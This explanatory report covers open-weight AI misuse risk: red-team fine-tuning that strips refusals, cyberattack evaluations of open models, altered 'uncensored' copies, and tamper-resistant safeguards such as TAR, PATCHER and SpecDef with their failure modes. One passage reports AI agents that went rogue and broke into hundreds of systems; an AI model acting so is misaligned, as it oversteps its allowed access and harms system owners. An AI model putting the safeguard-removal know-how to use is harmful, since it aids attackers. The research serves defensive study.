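A controlled trial comes closest to the definition of uplift. Researchers give novices a harmless task that resembles one step of an attack. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use a model. The difference in success rate between the groups is the uplift. Such trials take a long time, and small ones are hard to interpret. Suppose 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 8 of 50 succeed with it. The estimated uplift is 6 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about minus 7 to plus 19. The researchers would report no significant effect, even though the model might have nearly tripled the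 success rate.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the most harmful performance they can out of a model, for example by removing its refusals and giving it better tools. Their results show what a skilled attacker could achieve, which may be far more than a beginner could. Records of real incidents show what bad actors have done, but they come late, omit undetected incidents, and rarely reveal what the attacker could have done without AI.

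A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is much easier to test than its ability to help with biological ones. Testers can let a model attack an isolated copy of a network from start to finish. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so researchers test written answers and harmless laboratory steps, then judge what the results imply about a whole attack.

### Biology: OpenAI tries to make its own model dangerous

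Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests, but that is a poor guide to what the model will do after a bad actor fine-tunes it. The team therefore fine-tuned the model themselves. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, at least a million dollars' worth of computing time and the ability to collect specialist data, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

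The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it on biology questions, let it practise searching the web, and gave it extra training in its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The released model refused to answer long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, so it scored zero. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20 percent. It still did worse than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, which matters because experiments often fail for reasons that no written procedure mentions. For one troubleshooting test, biologists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had carried out themselves. These procedures do not appear online, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Twelve experts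 took the same test for comparison.

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High, on one of the team's own biology tests and lower on the rest. Wallace and colleagues also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On those, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web access. The version that OpenAI planned to release added little to what people could already download, since another open model scored about as well on most tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

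OpenAI had a commercial interest in this result, although it had better training tools than almost any attacker. The study could have missed some danger because the team had fairly little specialist training data, gave the model only simple tools, and did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But the team also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably understated what an attacker could already do with those and overstated what gpt-oss added. Because no novices took part, the study measured the model's ability and not the uplift itself.

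Someone with access to an expert AI model still has to do the physical work of an attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller wars affect terrorism, judges that AI can help with planning but that major barriers to carrying out an attack remain. It argues that war zones teach people how to use a weapon under real conditions and get around countermeasures, which open AI models cannot. For example, drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 through the spread of human skill. The paper stresses that its judgment could be wrong in either direction, and that the danger could be significantly higher than it concludes, particularly for biological attacks.

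### Cyberattack: from competition puzzles to whole networks

Wallace and colleagues also tried to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability, and mostly failed. They trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. On a separate set of professional-level puzzles, its improvement was within the margin of error, and its score stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, which require a model to chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

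The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked hacking skill. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

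Within a year, an open model had finished a long simulated attack on its own. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, just before its weights were due to become public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten tries and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier, reached step 11 on average. The strongest American closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten tries.

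Kimi K3 was less successful at writing exploits, code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers did not intend. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any code they like, while the strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions are less useful to an attacker than these scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

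Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, announced in August, did produce complete exploits. In April, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could build such exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, concludes that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays Anthropic's figures. GLM-5.3 succeeded on ExploitBench in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 percent, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 attempts. That difference is too small to say which model is better. On 100 tasks with other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 gained full control in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 never did. Anthropic's ExploitBench results are not directly comparable with the government testers' results, because Anthropic counted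 attempts and the government testers counted flaws.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. This was a single session run by an expert who knew where to point the model, so it is stronger evidence of the model's ability than of what a novice could do with it.

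Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may benefit if customers and governments distrust open Chinese models. But testers with less at stake also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Fasano and colleagues cite a September assessment in which CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that, in tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

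An attacker whose attempts often fail can keep trying, and open models make this cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that is a weaker attacker. Ten runs with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460.

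The simulated networks are easier targets than well-defended real ones. In The Last Ones, nobody watches for intruders, setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker, and the designers deliberately left a route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directs it to and gives it network access.

AI can also break into real systems, as closed models have shown. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a study of AI-enabled terrorism, that AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta went rogue in 2026 and broke into hundreds of business and government systems. These were not cases of misuse, because nobody used the agents to cause harm on purpose, but a bad actor could use a similar model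 that way.

Defenders benefit from the same abilities. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails had stopped leading closed American models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated because ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, which is faster than hospitals can.

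### How far do open models trail closed ones?

The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that does equally well on the same tests. It matters because defenders can use the time to prepare, and because tests of today's best closed models give an idea of what anyone may soon be able to download without the safeguards.

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyberattack, UK AISI gave both kinds 70 tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best models from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence,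 since it has few simulated networks and a model may stall because it loses track of a long task, not because it lacks hacking skill.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise compared the model with earlier closed ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also has a cybersecurity version. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used that version to place GLM-5.3, so its estimate is the most recent of those below.

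| Estimate | Date | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months, for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months, for GLM-5.2 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | After GLM-5.3's announcement in August 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

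The estimates fit Scott Alexander's rough figure of six months but differ on whether open models are catching up. AISI earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed in its tests. Epoch AI's figures for general ability have hardly changed. The lag also depends on the skill. If Barry's six to seven months count back from August, GLM-5.3 has the overall cyber ability of closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. But it nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, only about four months after Anthropic announced that model.

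Models can also improve a lot in a few months. The four-month gap that Epoch AI measured was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models improve faster and the lag in months stays the same, the difference in ability will grow, but a dangerous ability will still reach downloadable models soon after it first appears.

### Altered copies and documented misuse

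In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Transformer). The company's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but a model that no longer refuses requests is not necessarily designed for either. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. The same creator still offered another altered GLM-5.3 there and claimed that it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

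Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that doing so merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished product to everyone is different. An altered copy therefore adds more risk when the person downloading it could not have made it themselves, because it saves an expert only a little time.

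Much of the documented misuse involves hosted models, whose developers can see what users ask for. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI reports of people, including groups linked to governments, using language models to write phishing messages and exploits. Evidence of state use is harder to obtain for open models. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that the Chinese military had used Meta's open-weight models, although the licence forbade it. The paper said in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but cautioned against taking this as evidence of safety. Small-scale misuse could go unrecorded, since nobody monitors a downloaded copy, but a mass-casualty attack would be hard to miss even if investigators never learned that AI had played a part.

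Terrorist groups have taken an interest in AI. Former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group that began in Nigeria, said in interviews in 2025 and 2026 that they had started using AI years earlier. Juelich (2026), who conducted the interviews, concludes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the group has made AI part of its fighting and daily operations. The interviews show that a violent group finds AI useful, but they don't show how many of its attacks would have failed without it.

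Juelich also describes a test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress. The office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. People normally use all four as hosted models, which their developers control, but that control did not prevent the models from producing the plans. The test did not measure uplift, which would require comparing the plans with what the investigators could have made without AI.

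Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects gradual change, with AI making propaganda, recruitment and planning easier for extremists while also strengthening the tools governments use against them. None of these uses is nearly as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, though better planning could make conventional attacks deadlier.

### A pre-mortem on the first major attack

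In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what could have caused it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Juelich and colleagues, October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may happen, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means.

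Casper told Pazzanese that a major event means a terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds come from laws on advanced AI. Casper expects that the cause of such an event will probably be either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This prediction covers most of the ways a terrorist could get help from AI, but it would be wrong if the decisive help came from a closed model with good safeguards, for instance through a new jailbreak.

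Casper and colleagues set their threshold for a major event far below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, which would now mean more than 1.2 billion deaths or a long economic collapse. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a major event and be a strong reason to act, but it would not show that a small group can destroy civilisation.

### How near is the capability that the nuclear argument assumes?

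Open models are closest to doing serious harm by themselves in cyberattack, where they can already do much of the work. In August 2026 Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues judged that such models already existed. But a simulated network of 20 weakly defended machines is very different from a country's power grid or hospitals. The victims of most computer attacks can also restore their systems and fix the flaw. Present open models therefore seem more likely to cause frequent, expensive attacks than harm on the scale of a nuclear weapon. That could change if they became able to get past active defenders and attack many essential services at once.

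The nuclear comparison would fit biology better if the capability existed, because a single success could be enough. The 2025 tests of gpt-oss did not find it, but they are weak evidence about the open models of late 2026. In July 2025 OpenAI was already treating its closed system ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. If open models trail by four to seven months in biology too, they had caught up with it by early 2026. UK AISI warns against inferring other abilities from its cyber results, so this estimate is a reason to test the newest open models, not a finding about them. High capability means that a model can help a novice with known biological threats, but the novice must still succeed in the laboratory. A trial in which novices do harmless laboratory work using a current open model with its refusals removed would be more informative about this than another set of written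 questions.

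## Can safeguards be made impossible to remove?

Fine-tuning removed almost all of gpt-oss-120b's refusals in OpenAI's tests, and people have published thousands of altered open models. A developer who wants to release a model's weights and still prevent misuse therefore needs a safeguard that survives retraining.

A safeguard could make its removal require more time, data or computing power, make it impractical for all but skilled or wealthy groups, or make it impossible. Some methods have made removal harder, mostly on small models and against attacks like the ones their developers prepared for. Nobody has shown that a method makes removal impractical for most people, and nobody has come close to making it impossible.

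### Why trained refusal is fragile

A language model calculates how likely each possible piece of text is to come next. Refusal training adjusts the weights so that the opening words of a refusal become the most likely continuation of a harmful request. It penalises the model for giving harmful answers, but not for containing the knowledge behind them. A fairly small change in how the model responds is enough to avoid the penalty. Deleting the knowledge would also avoid it, but would do more damage, because much of that knowledge also supports harmless answers about chemistry, medicine or programming.

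Further training can undo the safeguards trained into a model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, cite studies in which a handful of fine-tuning steps defeated refusal training. (Each step makes one small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.) *Beyond the Binary* warns that users can also weaken safeguards accidentally while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often fail to detect this.

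Developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. The original model answered 70.5 percent correctly. An unlearning method called RMU lowered this to 31.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. When the researchers then attacked the model by fine-tuning it, its average score rose to 64.9 percent. This quick recovery suggests that RMU had hidden most of the knowledge rather than deleted it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* likewise concludes from earlier research that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has acquired it.

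Creating an ability is far more expensive than uncovering one that a model already has. Estimates by Bengio and colleagues and by Guest and colleagues suggest that developing a leading model costs roughly a million times as much as removing most of a model's safety features, though the two estimates refer to different models. Tamper-resistant training is meant to raise the cost of removal towards the cost of development. Raising it further wouldn't help, because an attacker would then build a comparable model instead.

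### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method in which the developer repeatedly simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. The researchers assume an attacker who has the weights and can change them freely, but spends far less than it cost to pre-train the model.

The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, which does not need to resist tampering. Training then looks for the weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

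λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights |
| attack(θ) | The weights after a simulated attempt to retrain the model |
| E[ ] | The average over simulated attacks, which the developer draws at random from a prepared set |
| D_TR | Examples of the material the model should be unable to handle |
| L_TR | The tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model still does badly on D_TR |
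| D_retain | Examples of ordinary, harmless text |
| L_retain | The retain loss, which is low when the model does well on D_retain before any attack |
| λ_TR, λ_retain | Fixed numbers that set how much each part counts |

The first part of the sum is about the model after an attack, and the second is about the model that honest users download. Without the second part, the developer could succeed by replacing all the weights with random numbers, which would make the model of little use to attackers or anyone else.

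The retain loss has two parts of its own:

L_retain(θ; D_retain) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_start(x)‖² ]

Here x is a passage from D_retain, and E averages over such passages. L_LM is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text. h_θ(x) denotes the numbers the model computes internally while processing x, and h_start(x) denotes the corresponding numbers from the model before tamper-resistance training. The squared distance between them penalises changes in how the model processes harmless text.

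One round of training goes as follows:

1. The developer copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. The developer tests the attacked copy on examples from D_TR and calculates which change to the weights would have made it do worse.
3. The developer does the same with other simulated attacks and averages the results.
4. Using harmless text, the developer calculates which change to the original weights would best preserve ordinary performance.
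5. The developer adds the two changes together, multiplying each by its λ, moves the original weights a small distance in that direction and discards the copies.

To protect against the recovery of biological knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds with λ_TR set to 4 and λ_retain set to 1.

In the second step, TAR treats the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights, so it can apply a correction calculated for the attacked copy directly to the original. An exact calculation would have to trace how a change to the starting weights affects each of the 64 attack steps that follow. The shortcut keeps the amount of computation manageable, but the correction is only approximate.

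The choice of tamper-resistance loss also mattered a lot. When the researchers tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again, so the attack was only briefly delayed. They did better with a loss that rewards uncertainty, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over many possible continuations. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

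Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the finished models with up to 26 different attacks, most of them much longer than the simulated ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives scores on general questions outside the protected subject, before any attack.

| Protected subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
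|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

These results were much better than those of any earlier method, but the model's general knowledge score fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR helped less with refusal. After attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model, and the model's score on a ten-point test of conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

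The scores after attacks are averages, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose that 25 of 26 attacks leave the model scoring 25 percent, the same as guessing, and the last one restores its full score of 70.5 percent. The average is then only 26.8 percent. An attacker can try several methods and keep the most capable copy, so the defence's worst result matters more than its average. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR held up less consistently against some attacks that differed from the simulated ones.

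### What remained under systematic testing

Developers of defences have usually tested them with attacks and metrics of their own choosing, so their results are hard to compare. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers find that the best methods withstand several hundred. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sets out to test models and defences under the same conditions.

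Researchers tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had built-in defences, against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning for harmless purposes. For each combination of model and method, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

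An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This limit excludes attacks that damage a model so badly that it complies with every request but retains little knowledge. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that appeared most harmful was one whose score on the general test had fallen from 59 percent to 18 percent.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defence, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR did better than the other defences, lowering the worst case for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But the version with TAR scored about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of that drop, and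 wrong answers for the rest. Such a loss would make the model far less attractive to honest users, who could choose another one.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. On average across the malicious attacks, TAR reduced harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences reduced the Llama models' general scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, but the models' average harmfulness after attacks was still at least 0.70.

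The defences helped more against a deliberately weak attack that was short and used few harmful examples. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against a full-strength version of the same attack, none of the tuned defences kept harmfulness below 0.82. Most of these methods were designed for weaker attackers, so this failure does not contradict everything their developers reported.

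These tests cover refusal, not attempts to remove knowledge, and a high harmfulness score does not mean that a small model could give anyone real uplift. Most of the models tested were much smaller than the leading open ones. Hossain and colleagues ran preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights and no added defences, and found them about as easy to alter as smaller models from the same families.

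### Practising against longer attacks

TAR has to simulate new attacks for every small adjustment, so simulating long ones quickly takes too much compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which needs less compute because it simulates a long attack once and uses the result many times.

The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records how far each weight has moved. This displacement, δ, represents the attack. The developer then trains the original model on safe responses to harmful requests for 1,000 steps, using this loss:

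L_def(θ) = α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

L is the model's error in producing the safe responses, so L(θ) measures how safe the model is as released, and L(θ + δ) measures how safe it is after the recorded attack. α sets the balance between the two, and the researchers used 0.5. After the 1,000 steps, the developer simulates a fresh attack on the improved model. The cycle runs 15 times.

The researchers give a mathematical reason for both features. Let T_train be the number of steps in the simulated attack, T_test the number in the real one, and η the size of each step, which is very small. The developer can only estimate which change would best protect the model against the real attack. The upper bound on the error of this estimate includes a term proportional to η(T_test − T_train), so longer simulations help until they are as long as the real attack. Reusing the displacement for k steps,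 with attacks of length T, adds a term proportional to η²Tk. Because η² is tiny, moderate reuse adds little error. In the experiments, protection improved quickly as the simulated attacks grew from 50 to 300 steps, and more slowly after that.

Both results assume that the simulated and real attacks use the same harmful data and step size. The developer can't ensure this, because the attacker chooses the real data and settings. The next table shows how much the data matters, giving the percentage of harmful requests that a model fulfilled after an attack, with ordinary safety training and with PATCHER.

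| Model and source of the attack data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, same source as in training | 56.0 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, second source | 70.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, third source | 76.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, same source as in training | 56.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama3-8B, same source as in training | 90.7 | 56.4 |

PATCHER reduced harmful answers in every case, by up to two thirds, but most of the protection was lost with data from the third source. The largest model, with 8 billion weights, still fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests, and gpt-oss-120b is about fifteen times larger.

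The size of the improvement also depends on who judges the answers. The main results come from an AI judge, Qwen3-Max. By its ratings, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, PATCHER cut harmful answers on the smallest model from about 51 percent to 21 percent. Four other AI models that judged the same experiment also rated PATCHER better than ordinary safety training, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points, because they classified far fewer of the answers as harmful in the first place. A student who labelled a sample of answers by hand agreed with Qwen3-Max most of the time, which gives its ratings some support, but the claim of a two-thirds reduction is less secure than the claim that PATCHER helps.

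The researchers also varied their attacks. Several variations raised the share of harmful answers above 40 percent, and at least one raised it above 60 percent. The researchers suggest simulating more kinds of attack during training. This would probably close the gaps they found, but an attacker can look for new ones after the release, when the developer can no longer improve the released copies.

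PATCHER takes the developer little extra time. It took 2.25 hours in a setting where ordinary safety training took one, or 1.55 hours on more hardware. Unlike TAR, it also seems to preserve general ability. But it may make models harder for honest users to adapt. When the researchers fine-tuned a protected model to solve school mathematics problems with a method that needs less computing power because it changes relatively few weights, the model got 17 to 20 percent right, compared with about 30 percent after full fine-tuning. They suspect that making a model insensitive to limited changes in its weights also makes such methods less effective. Many people download open models because they can adapt them at low cost.

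### Making harmful retraining slow

Other defences are designed to make retraining take so many steps that an attacker gives up. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can work and proves that its effectiveness is limited.

Fine-tuning resembles walking downhill in fog. The height of the ground is the model's error, and at each step the algorithm measures the slope and moves the weights a short way down. If the slope changes sharply from place to place, a long step may overshoot and end up higher than before, so the steps must be short and the walk takes longer. Mathematicians call this sharpness of change curvature. For the fastest methods that use only the slope, under idealised conditions, the number of steps k that guarantees an error within ε of the lowest possible is about:

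k = √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

L is the largest curvature and d is the distance between the starting weights and the best ones. A hundredfold increase in L means about ten times as many steps. If L is large enough, the steps have to be so short that the computer's limited precision makes them useless, and training no longer works.

A defender could try to exploit three features of this landscape: dips that trap the algorithm, the distance d from the starting weights to good ones, and curvature. Bad dips are rare in large networks, hard to find and possible to escape. Increasing d is also unpromising because a pre-trained model already starts close to good weights for most tasks, so curvature is the remaining option.

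Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing what the model does. For example, a developer could rewrite a tiny model that multiplies its input by 2 so that it multiplies by 2,000 and then by 0.001. The output is the same, but adding 0.001 to the second number now doubles the output, while adding 0.001 to the original 2 would barely change it. SpecDef does something similar in selected layers of a neural network, with multipliers of a thousand to a billion.

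In the researchers' experiments, SpecDef barely affected the model's scores on general tests. Ordinary fine-tuning overcame every earlier defence they compared once they varied the settings. With a large enough multiplier, SpecDef made fine-tuning break down at every setting they tried. But it blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind, so a hospital could not adapt a protected model to its own records. The researchers hope that later versions can block only some kinds of training.

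SpecDef also fails against an attacker who understands it. Rosati and colleagues prove that such an attacker can restore the original speed of training by making the model larger, and that the necessary size grows much more slowly than the defender's multiplier. In their tests on a model with 360 million weights, an attacker facing a multiplier of 100,000 needed a model about four times as large as the protected one. Raising the multiplier a hundredfold, to 10 million, increased this to only about ten times as large. In the most demanding case, retraining needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming graphics cards have.

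The proof applies to more than SpecDef. Under standard assumptions about how neural networks behave, a defender can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, and an attacker can undo any such change with similar effort. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where somebody is. Slowing retraining can provide safety, for example by preventing a company from accidentally erasing a model's refusals while adapting it. Against a deliberate attack, they expect it to deter only people with little skill and few resources.

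### Costly, impractical or impossible?

The best evidence that safeguards can be made harder to remove comes from a method that starts during pre-training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, every 50 steps, used some of those documents to push the model away from learning medicine. They then measured how much medical text the model needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. A model with about a billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering and RMU.

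This is a twentyfold increase over filtering, with little damage to the model's general abilities. But the model had originally trained on about 20 billion tokens, so recovering the ability took only 0.01 percent as much text. The share was between 0.010 and 0.017 percent for all four sizes of model that Glarou and Jaggi trained. It stayed about the same because larger models needed more computation both to train and to recover the ability.

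If the same share applied to a model that cost $300 million to train, an attacker would need about $30,000 of computing. Nobody has tested this on such a large model, and the attacker would also need suitable data and some expertise. A barrier of that size would stop many people acting alone, but not a well-funded criminal group or a government.

Even if a safeguard were expensive to remove, most people could still get the unprotected model. One person can pay the cost and publish the altered copy, as people already do with models whose refusals they have removed. If 10,000 people download a copy that cost $30,000 to make, the cost per person is $3. Removal therefore has to be impractical for everyone who would be willing to share the result, which is much harder than making it impractical for the average user. An expensive removal process can still delay the first altered copy, and hosting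 sites can take down the copies they find. The delay is useful if defenders can use the time, for example to repair software that the model could help to attack.

There is no evidence that safeguards can be made impossible to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". In the extreme case, an attacker can replace every weight, which amounts to training a new model.

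That leaves a wide range between 0.01 percent and 100 percent of the cost of training, and nobody has proved that defences must stay near the bottom. The result of Rosati and colleagues sets a limit on defences that slow retraining but leave the model's abilities in place. An attacker who defeats such a defence can again retrain the model quickly, because it already knows most of what the attacker wants. If the model had never learned the dangerous material, retraining could take a long time even after the defence was defeated.

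## Can dangerous abilities be left out of a useful model?

Developers can keep a model from learning dangerous material by leaving it out of the training data. This has worked well in small models for narrow areas of scientific knowledge. It works less well for abilities that come from general skill, such as finding flaws in software, and it cannot stop people from using ordinary answers to cause harm.

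### How data filtering works

Data filtering means removing text on a chosen subject before pre-training. A language model's training data contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read and expensive even for a large AI model to check. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a filter that closely examines only the documents that look suspicious. They wanted to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon.

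1. A language model read 24,453 documents on dual-use biology and listed their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About 92 percent contained fewer than two of them, and the researchers kept those without further checks.
3. A small AI classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted material.
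4. The researchers removed the documents that scored above a chosen threshold.

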